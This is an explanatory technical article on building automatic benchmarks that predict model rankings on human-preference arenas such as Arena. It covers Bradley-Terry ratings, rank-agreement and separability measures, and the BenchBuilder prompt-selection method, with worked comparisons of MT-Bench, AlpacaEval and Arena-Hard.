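# Designing Benchmarks That Predict Language Model Rankings on Human-Preference Arenas

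## What an arena ranks and what a benchmark has to predict

A human-preference arena is a website where people give two language models the same question or task, read both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the one they prefer. The operator uses many such votes to compute a rating for each model and publishes a ranking. The largest of these sites is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, and then Arena in January 2026.

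Developers cite their models' positions on Arena at release, and many want to know those positions before anyone has voted, so they run automatic benchmarks. Each benchmark is a fixed list of prompts (the texts a user would type) that the developer gives to a model, usually with a second language model judging the responses in place of human voters. The benchmark works if it ranks models in the same order as the arena's voters later do. The difficulty of doing this depends on how people vote and how the arena's operator processes their votes.

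### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. In the version that Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes, the user enters a prompt and gets side-by-side responses from two unnamed models. The site reveals the models' names after the user votes. The user can then continue the conversation, but with a newly drawn pair of models.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, argued that thousands of strangers would never apply one marking scheme consistently, so they asked only which of two answers was better. They left the prompt box empty, with no suggested questions, to collect what people really ask. A user who could not decide could keep chatting until a winner emerged, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Nobody records why a voter preferred an answer, which may have been more accurate, friendlier or just longer.

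Arena's ratings count only votes cast while both models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*. This excludes votes from the site's side-by-side mode, where users pick the models. The operator also filters the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 a limit on heavily repeated prompts removed about 10 percent of submitted votes, and that a filter for prompts that try to unmask a model, such as "What is your name?", caught just under 4 percent.

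The source of battles has also changed. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it began counting those votes. These battles include the earlier conversation, and Arena found that they lean towards longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following. It also found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its maker had also built the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating calculation. A benchmark designed to predict Arena's text ratings therefore has a different target today than in early 2024, because the ratings summarize a different mixture of requests.

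### From votes to ratings

Votes are about pairs, while a leaderboard needs one number per model. Arena gets from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

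The computer then looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In this calculation, A scores 1 for each battle it wins and 0 for each it loses, and ties can score something in between. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, and the operator has to fix one point on the scale by convention.

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C, while A and C never meet. The odds in each pairing are 1.5 to 1. Under the rating model, odds multiply along the chain, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent of the time. This lets an arena rank hundreds of models even when most pairs have met rarely or never. It is a strong assumption, because real preferences may not follow this rule. Chiang and colleagues allowed for this by using "sandwich" error estimates, which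 stay valid in large samples when the rating model is only approximately right. They also weighted the battles so that every pairing counts equally, no matter how often the site served it. A rating is then best read as a one-number summary of how a model does against the whole field.

Arena prints strengths in Elo points, the unit familiar from chess. The conversion stretches the scale by $400/\ln 10$, about 174 points per unit of $\xi$, and adds a constant. In Elo points $R$ the formula becomes:

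$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points thus means odds of 10 to 1. Most leads that people argue about are far smaller. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place on its Text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and two models level behind it in third and fourth with 1,512. For a 15-point lead, $10^{-15/400}$ is about 0.917, and $1/1.917$ is about 0.522. Voters should prefer the leader in 52.2 percent of battles, that is, in 522 out of a thousand instead of 500. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model at 1,305 points on the same list, trails the leader by 222 points, and the formula still gives it more than one battle in five. (Arena's text ratings include style control, a correction for length and formatting, so these percentages describe answers of similar style.)

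When ratings differ this little, the number of votes behind each one matters. Arena publishes a confidence interval around each rating, shown as "±" on the leaderboard. The example code that LMArena released with its ranking software computes these intervals at the 95 percent level, meaning that if the votes were collected again many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited supply of similar votes would produce. The interval accounts for chance in which voters and prompts turned up, but not for the possibility that Arena's visitors want different things from a developer's own customers.

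IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from a Chinese technology news site, gives an idea of how interval width varies with vote count. In early September, Claude Opus 4.6 had 76,015 text votes and an interval of ±3, while the newly listed Claude Fable 5.1 had 2,906 votes and an interval of ±11. Opus 4.6 had about 26 times as many votes, and its interval was a little over a quarter as wide.

Because the ratings are uncertain, the ranks are too. Since November 2025 Arena has published both a raw rank, which is the position by rating, and a "rank spread", which runs from the best rank a model could hold to the worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In the September table, Fable 5.1 stood third with 1,504 points and an interval from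 1,493 to 1,515. No model's interval lay wholly above 1,515, so Fable 5.1 could have been first. At least ten other models had intervals reaching above 1,493, so it could also have been eleventh or lower. A benchmark that predicted eighth place for it would therefore have been consistent with the votes.

### The target in late 2026

Arena has grown much larger since its first academic description. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024. By 22 November 2026, the Text leaderboard alone ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. In June, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes across the whole platform. It also reported annualized revenue of $100 million, which comes from selling evaluations to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

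Arena has many rankings that a benchmark could try to predict. In the chat group, separate leaderboards cover text, web search, questions about images, and documents. Others rank models on building websites and on making or editing images and video, and the newest, for 3D work, opened on 24 November. The text leaderboard is further divided by kind of prompt, such as coding or expert-level questions. Each leaderboard has its own prompts and its own set of competing models, so a rating of 1,600 for web development can't be compared with a rating of 1,500 for text.

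The orders differ too, sometimes drastically. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered the web development ranking in first place, with 1,797 points in IT之家's table. It joined the Text leaderboard days later, yet in late November no OpenAI model was among the top fifteen there. A benchmark that tracked one of these leaderboards well would have predicted the other poorly.

The agent leaderboards differ even more from the Text leaderboard. They rank models that carry out longer tasks with tools such as a command line, and Arena scores them mainly on what happens during the session. For coding agents, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines task completion, praise versus complaints, how well the model follows corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line. On 22 November, the index covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points but ranked eighth on Text,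 while Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Text and seventh on the index. Because Arena builds the index from session signals, the formula above should not be used to convert the 107-point lead into a win probability, even though the scores look like Elo ratings. Most benchmarks that claim to predict "the Arena" are designed to predict the Text leaderboard, and evidence that they succeed there does not show that they can predict agent rankings.

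The date of a leaderboard also matters, more for predicting ranks than for predicting ratings. Between the September and November tables, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high reasoning setting went only from 1,505 points to 1,503, but it fell from second to seventh because newer models had entered above it. A useful prediction therefore names the leaderboard and the date, and gives a rating, or at least an order among a stated set of models.

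### Why developers want the answer early

The alternative to predicting a rating is to wait for enough votes to measure it. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and says that it typically takes more. A thousand votes are enough to place a model roughly but far too few to settle a close comparison. If two models 15 points apart met only each other, the stronger would be expected to win 52.2 percent of the votes, and it would take about 2,000 votes to distinguish that share from an even split at the 95 percent level. In practice, each model's votes are spread over many opponents. Fable 5.1 had an interval of ±11 after 2,906 votes. If two models each had an interval that wide and their errors were independent, the difference between them would be uncertain by about ±16, so a 15-point gap would still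 be in doubt.

A developer also has many more candidates than it could put before the public. Training produces a series of checkpoints (saved states of the model), and the developer may train several variants from a promising one, using different data or settings. Twenty candidates would need at least 20,000 votes. Arena does test unreleased models under anonymous labels, but most choices, such as which training data to keep or which checkpoint to continue from, come too early and too often for that. These decisions may be due within hours, which is enough time to run a benchmark with the same prompts for every candidate and get some answer.

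Entering the public arena is also a commitment, because under the same policy Arena will not pause or stop testing a publicly available model once it has begun, and it publishes the score at the end. A developer who expects a poor result would rather find out beforehand. In July 2026 Arena itself began offering early figures through AutoEval, which rates models automatically while human votes accumulate (Arena, 2026).

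An automatic substitute for an arena has to replace each step between a visitor's prompt and a model's leaderboard score, so it has five parts. The prompt set replaces the users' prompts. The judge, usually a language model, replaces the voters. The opponents are the models whose answers the judge compares with the candidate's; an arena draws them from its whole field, while a benchmark often uses only one. A scoring rule turns each judgment into a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or a mark out of ten. Aggregation combines those numbers into one score per model, using a plain average or a Bradley-Terry fit like the arena's own. Some benchmarks omit a part; for example, there is no opponent when the judge marks each answer by itself. A fault in any of the five parts can spoil the ranking, and you can't tell from the final score alone which part caused it.

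Three early benchmarks combine these parts in different ways, and much later work starts from one of them. Chiang and colleagues cited the first two as notable cases of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, approximating human judgment.

Members of the same Berkeley group released MT-Bench in 2023. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. GPT-4 marks every answer from 1 to 10, and a model's score is its average mark.

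AlpacaEval, from Stanford researchers in the same year, has 805 mostly short instructions. A judge model compares each of the candidate's answers with the answer of one fixed opponent, called the anchor, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the candidate wins.

The team behind Arena released Arena-Hard in 2024, using an automatic filter to select 500 demanding prompts from those Arena users had submitted. GPT-4 Turbo compared each candidate's answers with those of an older GPT-4, and the team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the judgments.

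## Measuring whether a benchmark agrees with an arena

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each produce a list of model scores, as does an arena. To check whether a benchmark agrees with an arena, a developer compares how the two rank the models they have in common. There are several ways to measure this agreement, and they can give very different results for the same benchmark. In a 2024 comparison of 20 models, MT-Bench scored 89.9 percent on one common measure and 26.6 percent on another.

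Suppose an arena ranks four models in the order A, B, C, D, and its confidence intervals separate every pair except B and C. A benchmark ranks the same models A, C, B, D, but its intervals are wider and separate only the three pairs that include D. The benchmark therefore places D last with confidence. It reverses the arena's order of B and C, but the intervals for those two models overlap in both rankings.

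### Comparing the two orders

Spearman's rho compares the rank each model holds on the two lists. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and there are $n$ models and no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the example, B and C are each off by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Identical orders give 1 and exactly opposite orders give −1. Many papers report rho as a percentage, which here would be 80 percent.

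Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. It takes the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{same} - \text{opposite}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four models make six pairs. The lists order five pairs the same way and one the opposite way, so tau is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. Tau is the easier of the two measures to interpret, because a tau of $t$ means that the lists agree on the order of a fraction $(1+t)/2$ of the pairs, as *PerfArena* (2026) notes in its comparison of rankings across programming languages. Here that fraction is five out of six, or 83 percent.

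Because rho squares rank differences, it penalizes one badly misplaced model more than several slightly misplaced ones. Among six models, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours reverses the order of three pairs, and so does moving a single model down three places. Tau is 0.6 in both cases, while rho is 0.83 for the swaps and 0.66 for the single move.

Measuring agreement requires a rule for ties, and papers don't all use the same one. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether small generated benchmarks preserve the ranking of a larger one, reports the share of model pairs that the small benchmark puts in the same order as the larger one. It leaves out pairs tied on the larger benchmark but counts a tie on the small benchmark as a mistake. For Spearman's rho, it gives tied models the average of the ranks they share.

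Rho and tau depend only on the models' rank order. They treat two models 2 Elo points apart the same as two models 200 points apart, and they do not account for overlapping intervals. In the example, the whole loss comes from the order of B and C, which the arena's votes have not settled.

Correlation values are also hard to compare between studies. Swapping two neighbours lowers rho by 0.2 among four models, by 0.017 among nine, and by 0.0015 among twenty. The mix of models also matters, since almost any sensible test can put a very strong model above a very weak one. On a set of nine models, *Auto-Arena* (2024) reported correlations with Chatbot Arena of 82.9 percent for MT-Bench, 82.1 for AlpacaEval and 85.7 for Arena-Hard, all lower than on the 20 models discussed below. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings built with different anchors against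 Arena's Text leaderboard and found an average tau of 0.48, meaning about 74 percent of pairs were in the same order. Without knowing which models were on the list, we can't tell whether this value reflects a worse method or a harder set of models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) partly addresses this problem by computing tau only on close pairs of models.

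### Allowing for uncertainty

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, argued that rank correlations can hide an unstable ranking. It proposed three other measures: separability, agreement with confidence, and a score for probability forecasts.

Separability and agreement both need a confidence interval around each model's benchmark score, which the team computed by bootstrapping. They built a new set of judgments by drawing at random from the benchmark's existing ones, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set was the same size as the original. They then recalculated every model's score from the new set. They did this 100 times and used the range containing the middle 95 percent of a model's scores as its interval.

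Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. The benchmark in the example separates three of the six pairs, so its separability is 50 percent. The arena separates five of the six, or 83 percent.

Requiring that the intervals not overlap is a fairly strict test. If two scores have equally wide intervals and independent errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, whereas an ordinary 95 percent test of the difference requires 1.96. Two models that a benchmark fails to separate may therefore still differ, and a direct test might well detect the difference.

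Separability doesn't measure whether the order is right, so a benchmark could score 100 percent while ranking models incorrectly. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had various automatic judges rank 20 models from 16,038 battles that people had already voted on. Some of these judges were reward models, which give answers a numerical score and are normally used to train other models. One of them, Starling-RM-34B, separated 77.4 percent of the pairs, slightly more than the 75.3 percent separated by GPT-4o mini with Arena-Hard's judging instructions. But Starling-RM-34B's agreement with the human ranking was 78.8 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for GPT-4o mini.

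Agreement with confidence brings the arena back in. In the definition that Li and colleagues published, a pair of models scores:

- 1 if the benchmark and the arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order;
- −1 if both separate them and the orders conflict;
- 0 if either the benchmark or the arena fails to separate them.

The agreement score is the average over all pairs. In the example, the three pairs that include D each score 1. The benchmark doesn't separate A from B or A from C, so those pairs score 0, and the pair of B and C also scores 0. The result is $3/6 = 0.5$.

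Benchmarks can get the same middling score for different reasons. Four confident matches and one confident conflict among six pairs would also give 0.5, and a developer should worry much more about the conflict than about a few undecided pairs. Separability helps distinguish these cases when the arena separates every pair, as it did in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024). In that paper, AlpacaEval had a separability of 73.3 percent and an agreement of 64.4 percent. Matches and conflicts together therefore made up 73.3 percent of the pairs, and matches exceeded conflicts by 64.4 percentage points, so AlpacaEval confidently reversed about 4.4 percent of the pairs. The paper's own benchmark scored 84.4 percent on both measures, so it confidently reversed none.

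Agreement also doesn't reflect how the benchmark compares models that the arena does not separate. If the benchmark in the example had scored C far above B, its agreement would still be 0.5, because that pair counts as 0 whatever the benchmark's result.

### Scoring the benchmark as a forecast

Non-overlap is a yes-or-no test, but a benchmark can give stronger or weaker evidence about which of two models is better. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, an April 2024 post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, proposed treating a benchmark as a forecaster that gives, for each pair of models, the probability that one will turn out stronger than the other.

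The forecast comes from the same bootstrap. If model $i$'s resampled scores have mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and follow a normal curve, the benchmark's probability that model $i$ is worse than model $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_j - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the two scores vary independently. The outcome $o_{ij}$ is 1 if the arena rates $i$ below $j$, and 0 otherwise. The pair-rank Brier score is the average squared error over the $N$ pairs:

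$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\{i,j\}} (\hat p_{ij} - o_{ij})^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

Two benchmarks can favour the same model with different probabilities, say 0.6 and 0.9. If the arena also favours that model, the squared error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the first benchmark and 0.01 for the second. If the arena favours the other model, the errors are 0.36 and 0.81. Rho and tau can't distinguish these benchmarks because both favour the same model.

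Which forecast does better in the long run depends on how often the favoured model wins. If it wins on 60 percent of such pairs, the average squared error is 0.24 for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.33 for forecasts of 0.9. If it wins on 90 percent of them, the averages are 0.18 and 0.09. A benchmark therefore does best by giving the probability that its evidence supports.

Suppose the benchmark gives A a 0.8 chance of being better than B and a 0.7 chance of being better than C, gives C a 0.6 chance of being better than B, and assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct order in each of the three pairs with D. The squared errors for the first three pairs are 0.04, 0.09 and, because the arena rates B above C, 0.36. The errors for the pairs with D are almost zero, so the Brier score, which is the average over all six pairs, is about 0.08. Nearly three quarters of that comes from B and C. The arena's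 intervals for these two models overlap, but the Brier score is calculated as if the order of their ratings were certain. Part of a benchmark's Brier score may therefore come from noise in the arena, and the score alone is not enough to determine how much.

For comparison, LMSYS treated a random sample of 20,000 human votes among the 20 models as if it were a benchmark, and the sample scored 0.08 against the full arena. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, so by this measure its forecasts were about as good as those from 20,000 votes.

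### The 2024 comparison

Li and colleagues applied all these measures to MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for answer length. They took the 20 models rated highest on Chatbot Arena on 13 April 2024 among those also on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, and used the ranking from English-language votes as the reference. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Vicuna 33B and Llama 2 70B, and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get. Neither Arena-Hard nor the arena ranking used style control. The paper's headline figure of 98.6 percent comes from a separate comparison in which both did.

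| Measure | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| Kendall's tau | 64.2% | 77.9% | 80.0% |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with confidence | 26.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Pair-rank Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.069 |

The three benchmarks look almost equally good by Spearman's rho. With 20 models, a rho of 89.9 percent means that the root-mean-square difference between benchmark rank and arena rank is about 2.6 places, and 93.2 percent means about 2.1 places. Even with a rho above 90 percent, a benchmark can misplace models by enough to matter to a developer hoping for a top-five place.

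Tau spreads the benchmarks out more. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and the tau values correspond to 34 reversed pairs for MT-Bench, 21 for AlpacaEval and 19 for Arena-Hard. The arena separated 163 of the pairs (85.8 percent). Arena-Hard's 19 reversals could all be among the 27 pairs the arena did not separate, but at least seven of MT-Bench's must be among the pairs it did. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard differ by only two pairs, which is too few to establish that one orders models better than the other.

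The large gap is in agreement, and MT-Bench's wide confidence intervals explain most of it. MT-Bench put 82 percent of the 190 pairs in the arena's order, but its agreement was only 26.6 percent because it separated only 43 pairs, and every pair it could not separate scored 0 even if the order was correct. The intervals are wide partly because MT-Bench has only 160 marked answers per model. Arena-Hard has 1,000 judgments per model, because the judge sees each of its 500 prompts twice, with the answers in swapped positions.

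MT-Bench was nearly as good as the other benchmarks for roughly ordering 20 very different models. But it would have been a poor tool for choosing between two similar models, because it usually wouldn't have shown clearly which was better.

The Brier score changes the order again, with MT-Bench ahead of AlpacaEval. LMSYS plotted each forecast against the arena's result and found MT-Bench underconfident, with many forecasts near 50% for pairs that the arena clearly separated. AlpacaEval had more forecasts that were confident and wrong, which the Brier score penalizes heavily because it squares errors. A developer who looked only at agreement would have missed this weakness.

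Small differences in these figures deserve little weight. In April, LMSYS had reported Spearman correlations of 91.3 percent for MT-Bench and 90.8 percent for AlpacaEval, using the same 20 models and leaderboard date. The later table lists 89.9 percent for MT-Bench and 91.9 percent for AlpacaEval, which reverses their order.

### Which pairs the agreement score counts

The agreement figures do not fit the published definition. Under that definition a pair can score 1 only if the arena separates it. The arena separated 85.8 percent of pairs, so no benchmark could average more than 85.8 percent over all of them, yet Arena-Hard has 90.9. A benchmark's own separability sets a limit in the same way, and MT-Bench's agreement of 26.6 percent is higher than its separability of 22.6. (The paper's running text gives MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6 percent, apparently by confusion with its separability.)

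The likely explanation is that the calculation left out pairs the arena could not separate. In an April 2024 post, LMSYS defined agreement only for model pairs that the reference "can separate with confidence". The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, posted in June, defined it as an average over all unique pairs but kept the post's agreement figures of 26.1, 81.2 and 89.1 percent. The wording seems to have changed while the calculation stayed the same. *Arena Learning*, a July 2024 paper by another team, also restricts its formula to pairs the reference can confidently separate (*Arena Learning*, 2024).

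Arithmetic supports this. Each pair contributes 1, 0 or −1, so the total must be a whole number. No whole number divided by 190 rounds to 90.9, 82.5 or 26.6 percent, but dividing whole numbers by 143 or 154 can produce all three. Neither divisor matches the 163 pairs implied by the arena's reported separability, so the team may have used a slightly different set of arena intervals for the agreement scores. The follow-up by Frick and colleagues, which shares several authors, has the same pattern. Its agreement scores are multiples of 1/132, although its 20 models also make 190 pairs.

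LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* repository does not contain the code for the calculation, which would confirm which version was used. It refers readers to the paper for the definition and to a separate online notebook for the code. The evidence for the restricted version is therefore the April definition and the arithmetic.

In the four-model example, the restricted version divides by the five pairs that the arena separates and gives $3/5 = 0.6$ instead of 0.5. A perfect benchmark can therefore reach 100 percent even when the arena does not separate every pair. But a developer who follows the paper's wording and averages over all pairs will get a lower score than the published ones for an equally good benchmark. The arena separates 85.8 percent of pairs, so a restricted score of 90.9 becomes about 78 when averaged over all of them. Anyone comparing a new benchmark with the 2024 figures should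 use the restricted version and report how many pairs it covers.

### A test against later votes

A measure is useful to a developer if a better score leads to better choices. Frick and colleagues tested this for reward models. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model and everything else the same. In September 2024 they put the copies on Chatbot Arena, along with three models without this training for comparison, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The copies' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216. The team then checked which measures, computed beforehand on the 16,038 existing battles, had predicted those ratings.

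Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau had almost no correlation with the results, while separability and agreement had some. The best predictor was accuracy, the share of individual battles in which the reward model preferred the same answer as the human voter. Frick and colleagues suggested that rankings are too coarse because they compress thousands of preferences into one position per model.

With only nine reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero, so the order of the measures is uncertain. Training a model on a judge's preferences is also a harder test of the judge than ranking finished models, because the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Still, a judge can rank 20 well-known models almost as the arena does but predict poorly which of several similar candidates people will prefer.

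## Selecting the test prompts

Most benchmark builders now select their prompts instead of taking a random sample of what an arena's users type. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines the ranking in an arena of this kind as an average over a population of prompts and over the preferences people would express on them, and a random sample would estimate that average without bias. But when Li and colleagues gave random samples of Arena's own prompts to a judge model, the resulting rankings matched Arena's far less well than a ranking from 500 prompts they had picked for difficulty. How builders select prompts determines which models the benchmark can distinguish and which kinds of user it leaves out.

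### The BenchBuilder procedure

Li and colleagues made the first Arena-Hard prompt set with their selection method, BenchBuilder. They began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts.

They then sorted the prompts by topic. An embedding model from OpenAI turned each prompt into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts about similar things. The UMAP algorithm shortened the lists, the HDBSCAN algorithm grouped prompts with similar lists, and a language model named each group. This produced about 4,000 topics.

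Next, GPT-4 Turbo labeled each prompt with the qualities it had from a list of seven: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt's quality score is the number of qualities it has. "Yo, what up my brother" scored 0. A question about who was US president in 1975 scored 4, because it is specific and factual, needs a correct answer, and relates to the real world. A physics problem about an accelerating airplane scored 6, missing only creativity, and a request for a program that counts the faces in a video scored 7.

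The team discarded every prompt that scored below 6 and every topic whose average was below 5. More than 500 topics remained. They drew 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each, which gave the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. Because every chosen topic contributes two prompts, a subject that users rarely raise counts as much as one they raise all the time. (The April 2024 description on Arena's site gives a stricter topic cut-off of 6, which only 250 topics passed. Anyone rebuilding the pipeline has to choose between the two versions.)

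Few prompts pass the filter. When Li and colleagues had the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo label 75,000 Arena prompts, 17.9 percent scored 6 or more and only 0.2 percent scored 7. Nearly every prompt that passes therefore lacks only one quality. A request for a love poem needs no technical accuracy and hardly any problem-solving, so it can score 5 at most and will fail even if it is a good test of a model's writing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

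The Arena-Hard paper estimates that labelling 200,000 prompts costs about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $45 with the open model Llama 3 70B. Both figures count only the prompts themselves, at an average of 250 tokens (word pieces) each. They leave out the roughly 300 words of instructions that the labelling model reads with each prompt and the explanation it writes for each quality, so a developer should budget several times as much. The cheaper labeller seems good enough. On ten models, a prompt set chosen by Llama had 86.0 percent agreement with Arena's ranking, compared with 88.4 percent for Arena-Hard, and both had a Spearman correlation of 96.4 percent.

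The team checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The labels matched 85.6 percent of the time. No whole number of prompts out of 200 gives that percentage, so the team probably counted matches across the 1,400 separate quality labels. If so, GPT-4 Turbo and the majority disagreed on about one quality per prompt, which is enough to move many prompts across a cut-off of 6. Because no people took part, the check shows only that strong models of the time broadly agreed on what makes a prompt demanding.

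### Selected prompts against random ones

A difficulty score is useful here only if high-scoring prompts better distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Li and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from three pairs of models, including GPT-4 versus Llama 2 70B, on 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7. In each pair, the stronger model won more often as the score rose. But GPT-4 Turbo both scored the prompts and judged the answers, so the test doesn't show whether human voters would also favor the stronger model more often on higher-scoring prompts.

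The better test compares whole rankings with Arena's. To do this, the team applied BenchBuilder to 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They found 185 good topics and took two prompts from each of the best 125 to make a set called Wild-Hard. They compared Wild-Hard with 250 random WildChat prompts, using GPT-4 Turbo to judge both. In a separate experiment, they compared Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500 Arena prompts.

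| Prompt set | Agreement with confidence | Separability | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Hard (250 selected) | 88.6% | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| WildChat, 250 random | 36.4% | 75.6% | 45.5% |
| Arena-Hard (500 selected) | 84.2% | 80.5% | 94.7% |
| Arena, 500 random, sample 1 | 57.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Arena, 500 random, sample 2 | 66.1% | 76.3% | 72.5% |

(Arena-Hard's figures are a little different from those in the 2024 comparison because here the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order.)

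The random sets separated slightly fewer pairs of models than the selected sets, but their main fault was much lower agreement with Arena. The WildChat percentages are consistent with a test on ten models, or 45 pairs, of which Arena separated 44. On that basis, Wild-Hard separated 39 pairs, all in Arena's order, while the random set separated 34 and reversed 9 of them. A developer using the random set would have had narrow confidence intervals but the wrong order for about one in four of the pairs it appeared to separate. The random set typically misplaced a model by three places, and Wild-Hard by about one.

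The failure of the random Arena samples is more surprising, because they came from the same population that Arena's ratings summarize. Their Brier scores were 0.215 and 0.162, and the first is not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. None of these experiments separates the effect of the quality filter from the effect of spreading prompts evenly over topics, because the random sets used neither.

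### The same judge with different prompts

Arena-Hard also outscored AlpacaEval in the 2024 comparison, but the two benchmarks differ in more than their prompts. Arena-Hard's judge chooses among five verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse", while AlpacaEval's only picks a winner. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* isolates the effect of the prompts by ranking the same 18 models with each prompt set, keeping the judge, the form of verdict and the aggregation the same. It compares the results with Arena's ranking of 30 July 2024.

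When GPT-4 Turbo picked a winner for every pair of models, Spearman's rho was 0.911 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.938 on Arena-Hard's. Arena-Hard's prompts also gave a higher rho with GPT-4o (0.944 versus 0.884) and with Mixtral 8x7B, a much weaker judge (0.744 versus 0.525). AlpacaEval has more prompts, so Arena-Hard's advantage didn't come from having more data. The gain is useful but modest for a strong judge, with GPT-4 Turbo's typical error falling from 2.2 places to 1.8.

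The researchers write that Arena-Hard's prompts "always" gave the higher correlation, but their own tables contain exceptions. They tried 12 judges with 12 combinations of verdict and aggregation, and in 24 of these 144 cases the correlation was lower with Arena-Hard's prompts. Five of the exceptions are among the 48 cases in their main table, and all five come from Llama 3.1 70B or Mixtral scoring each answer on its own. With one such combination, Llama's correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.721 with Arena-Hard's prompts. There were no exceptions with GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, or with any judge that picked a winner for every pair of models.

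This is probably because hard prompts demand more of the judge. Marking an answer to a difficult programming question requires knowledge of what a good answer would be, which a weak judge often lacks. A developer who has to use a small judge model should therefore test it on the hard prompts first, or have it compare answers instead of marking them.

### Hand-written and domain-specific sets

Before BenchBuilder, benchmark makers mostly wrote prompts themselves or borrowed them. MT-Bench's questions were written by hand. AlpacaEval's instructions come from the test sets of five earlier projects, including Self-Instruct and Open Assistant (*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*). *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that only 6 percent of AlpacaEval's instructions involve coding and 3 percent mathematics, while more than 20 instructions ask for recipes. Another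 asks for the capital of Australia, which any current model can answer. By contrast, over 57 percent of Arena-Hard's prompts involve coding and debugging.

A hand-written set might still have an advantage if its questions bring out consistent differences between models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined this using human votes on MT-Bench and Arena, and described the choice as one between coverage and separability. For the same pairs of models, Lee found that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. That ratio is probably too high. Arena prompts rarely repeat, so nearly every prompt has only one vote, and the calculation counts chance variation in that vote as a difference between prompts. Including the variation within MT-Bench's prompts as well lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

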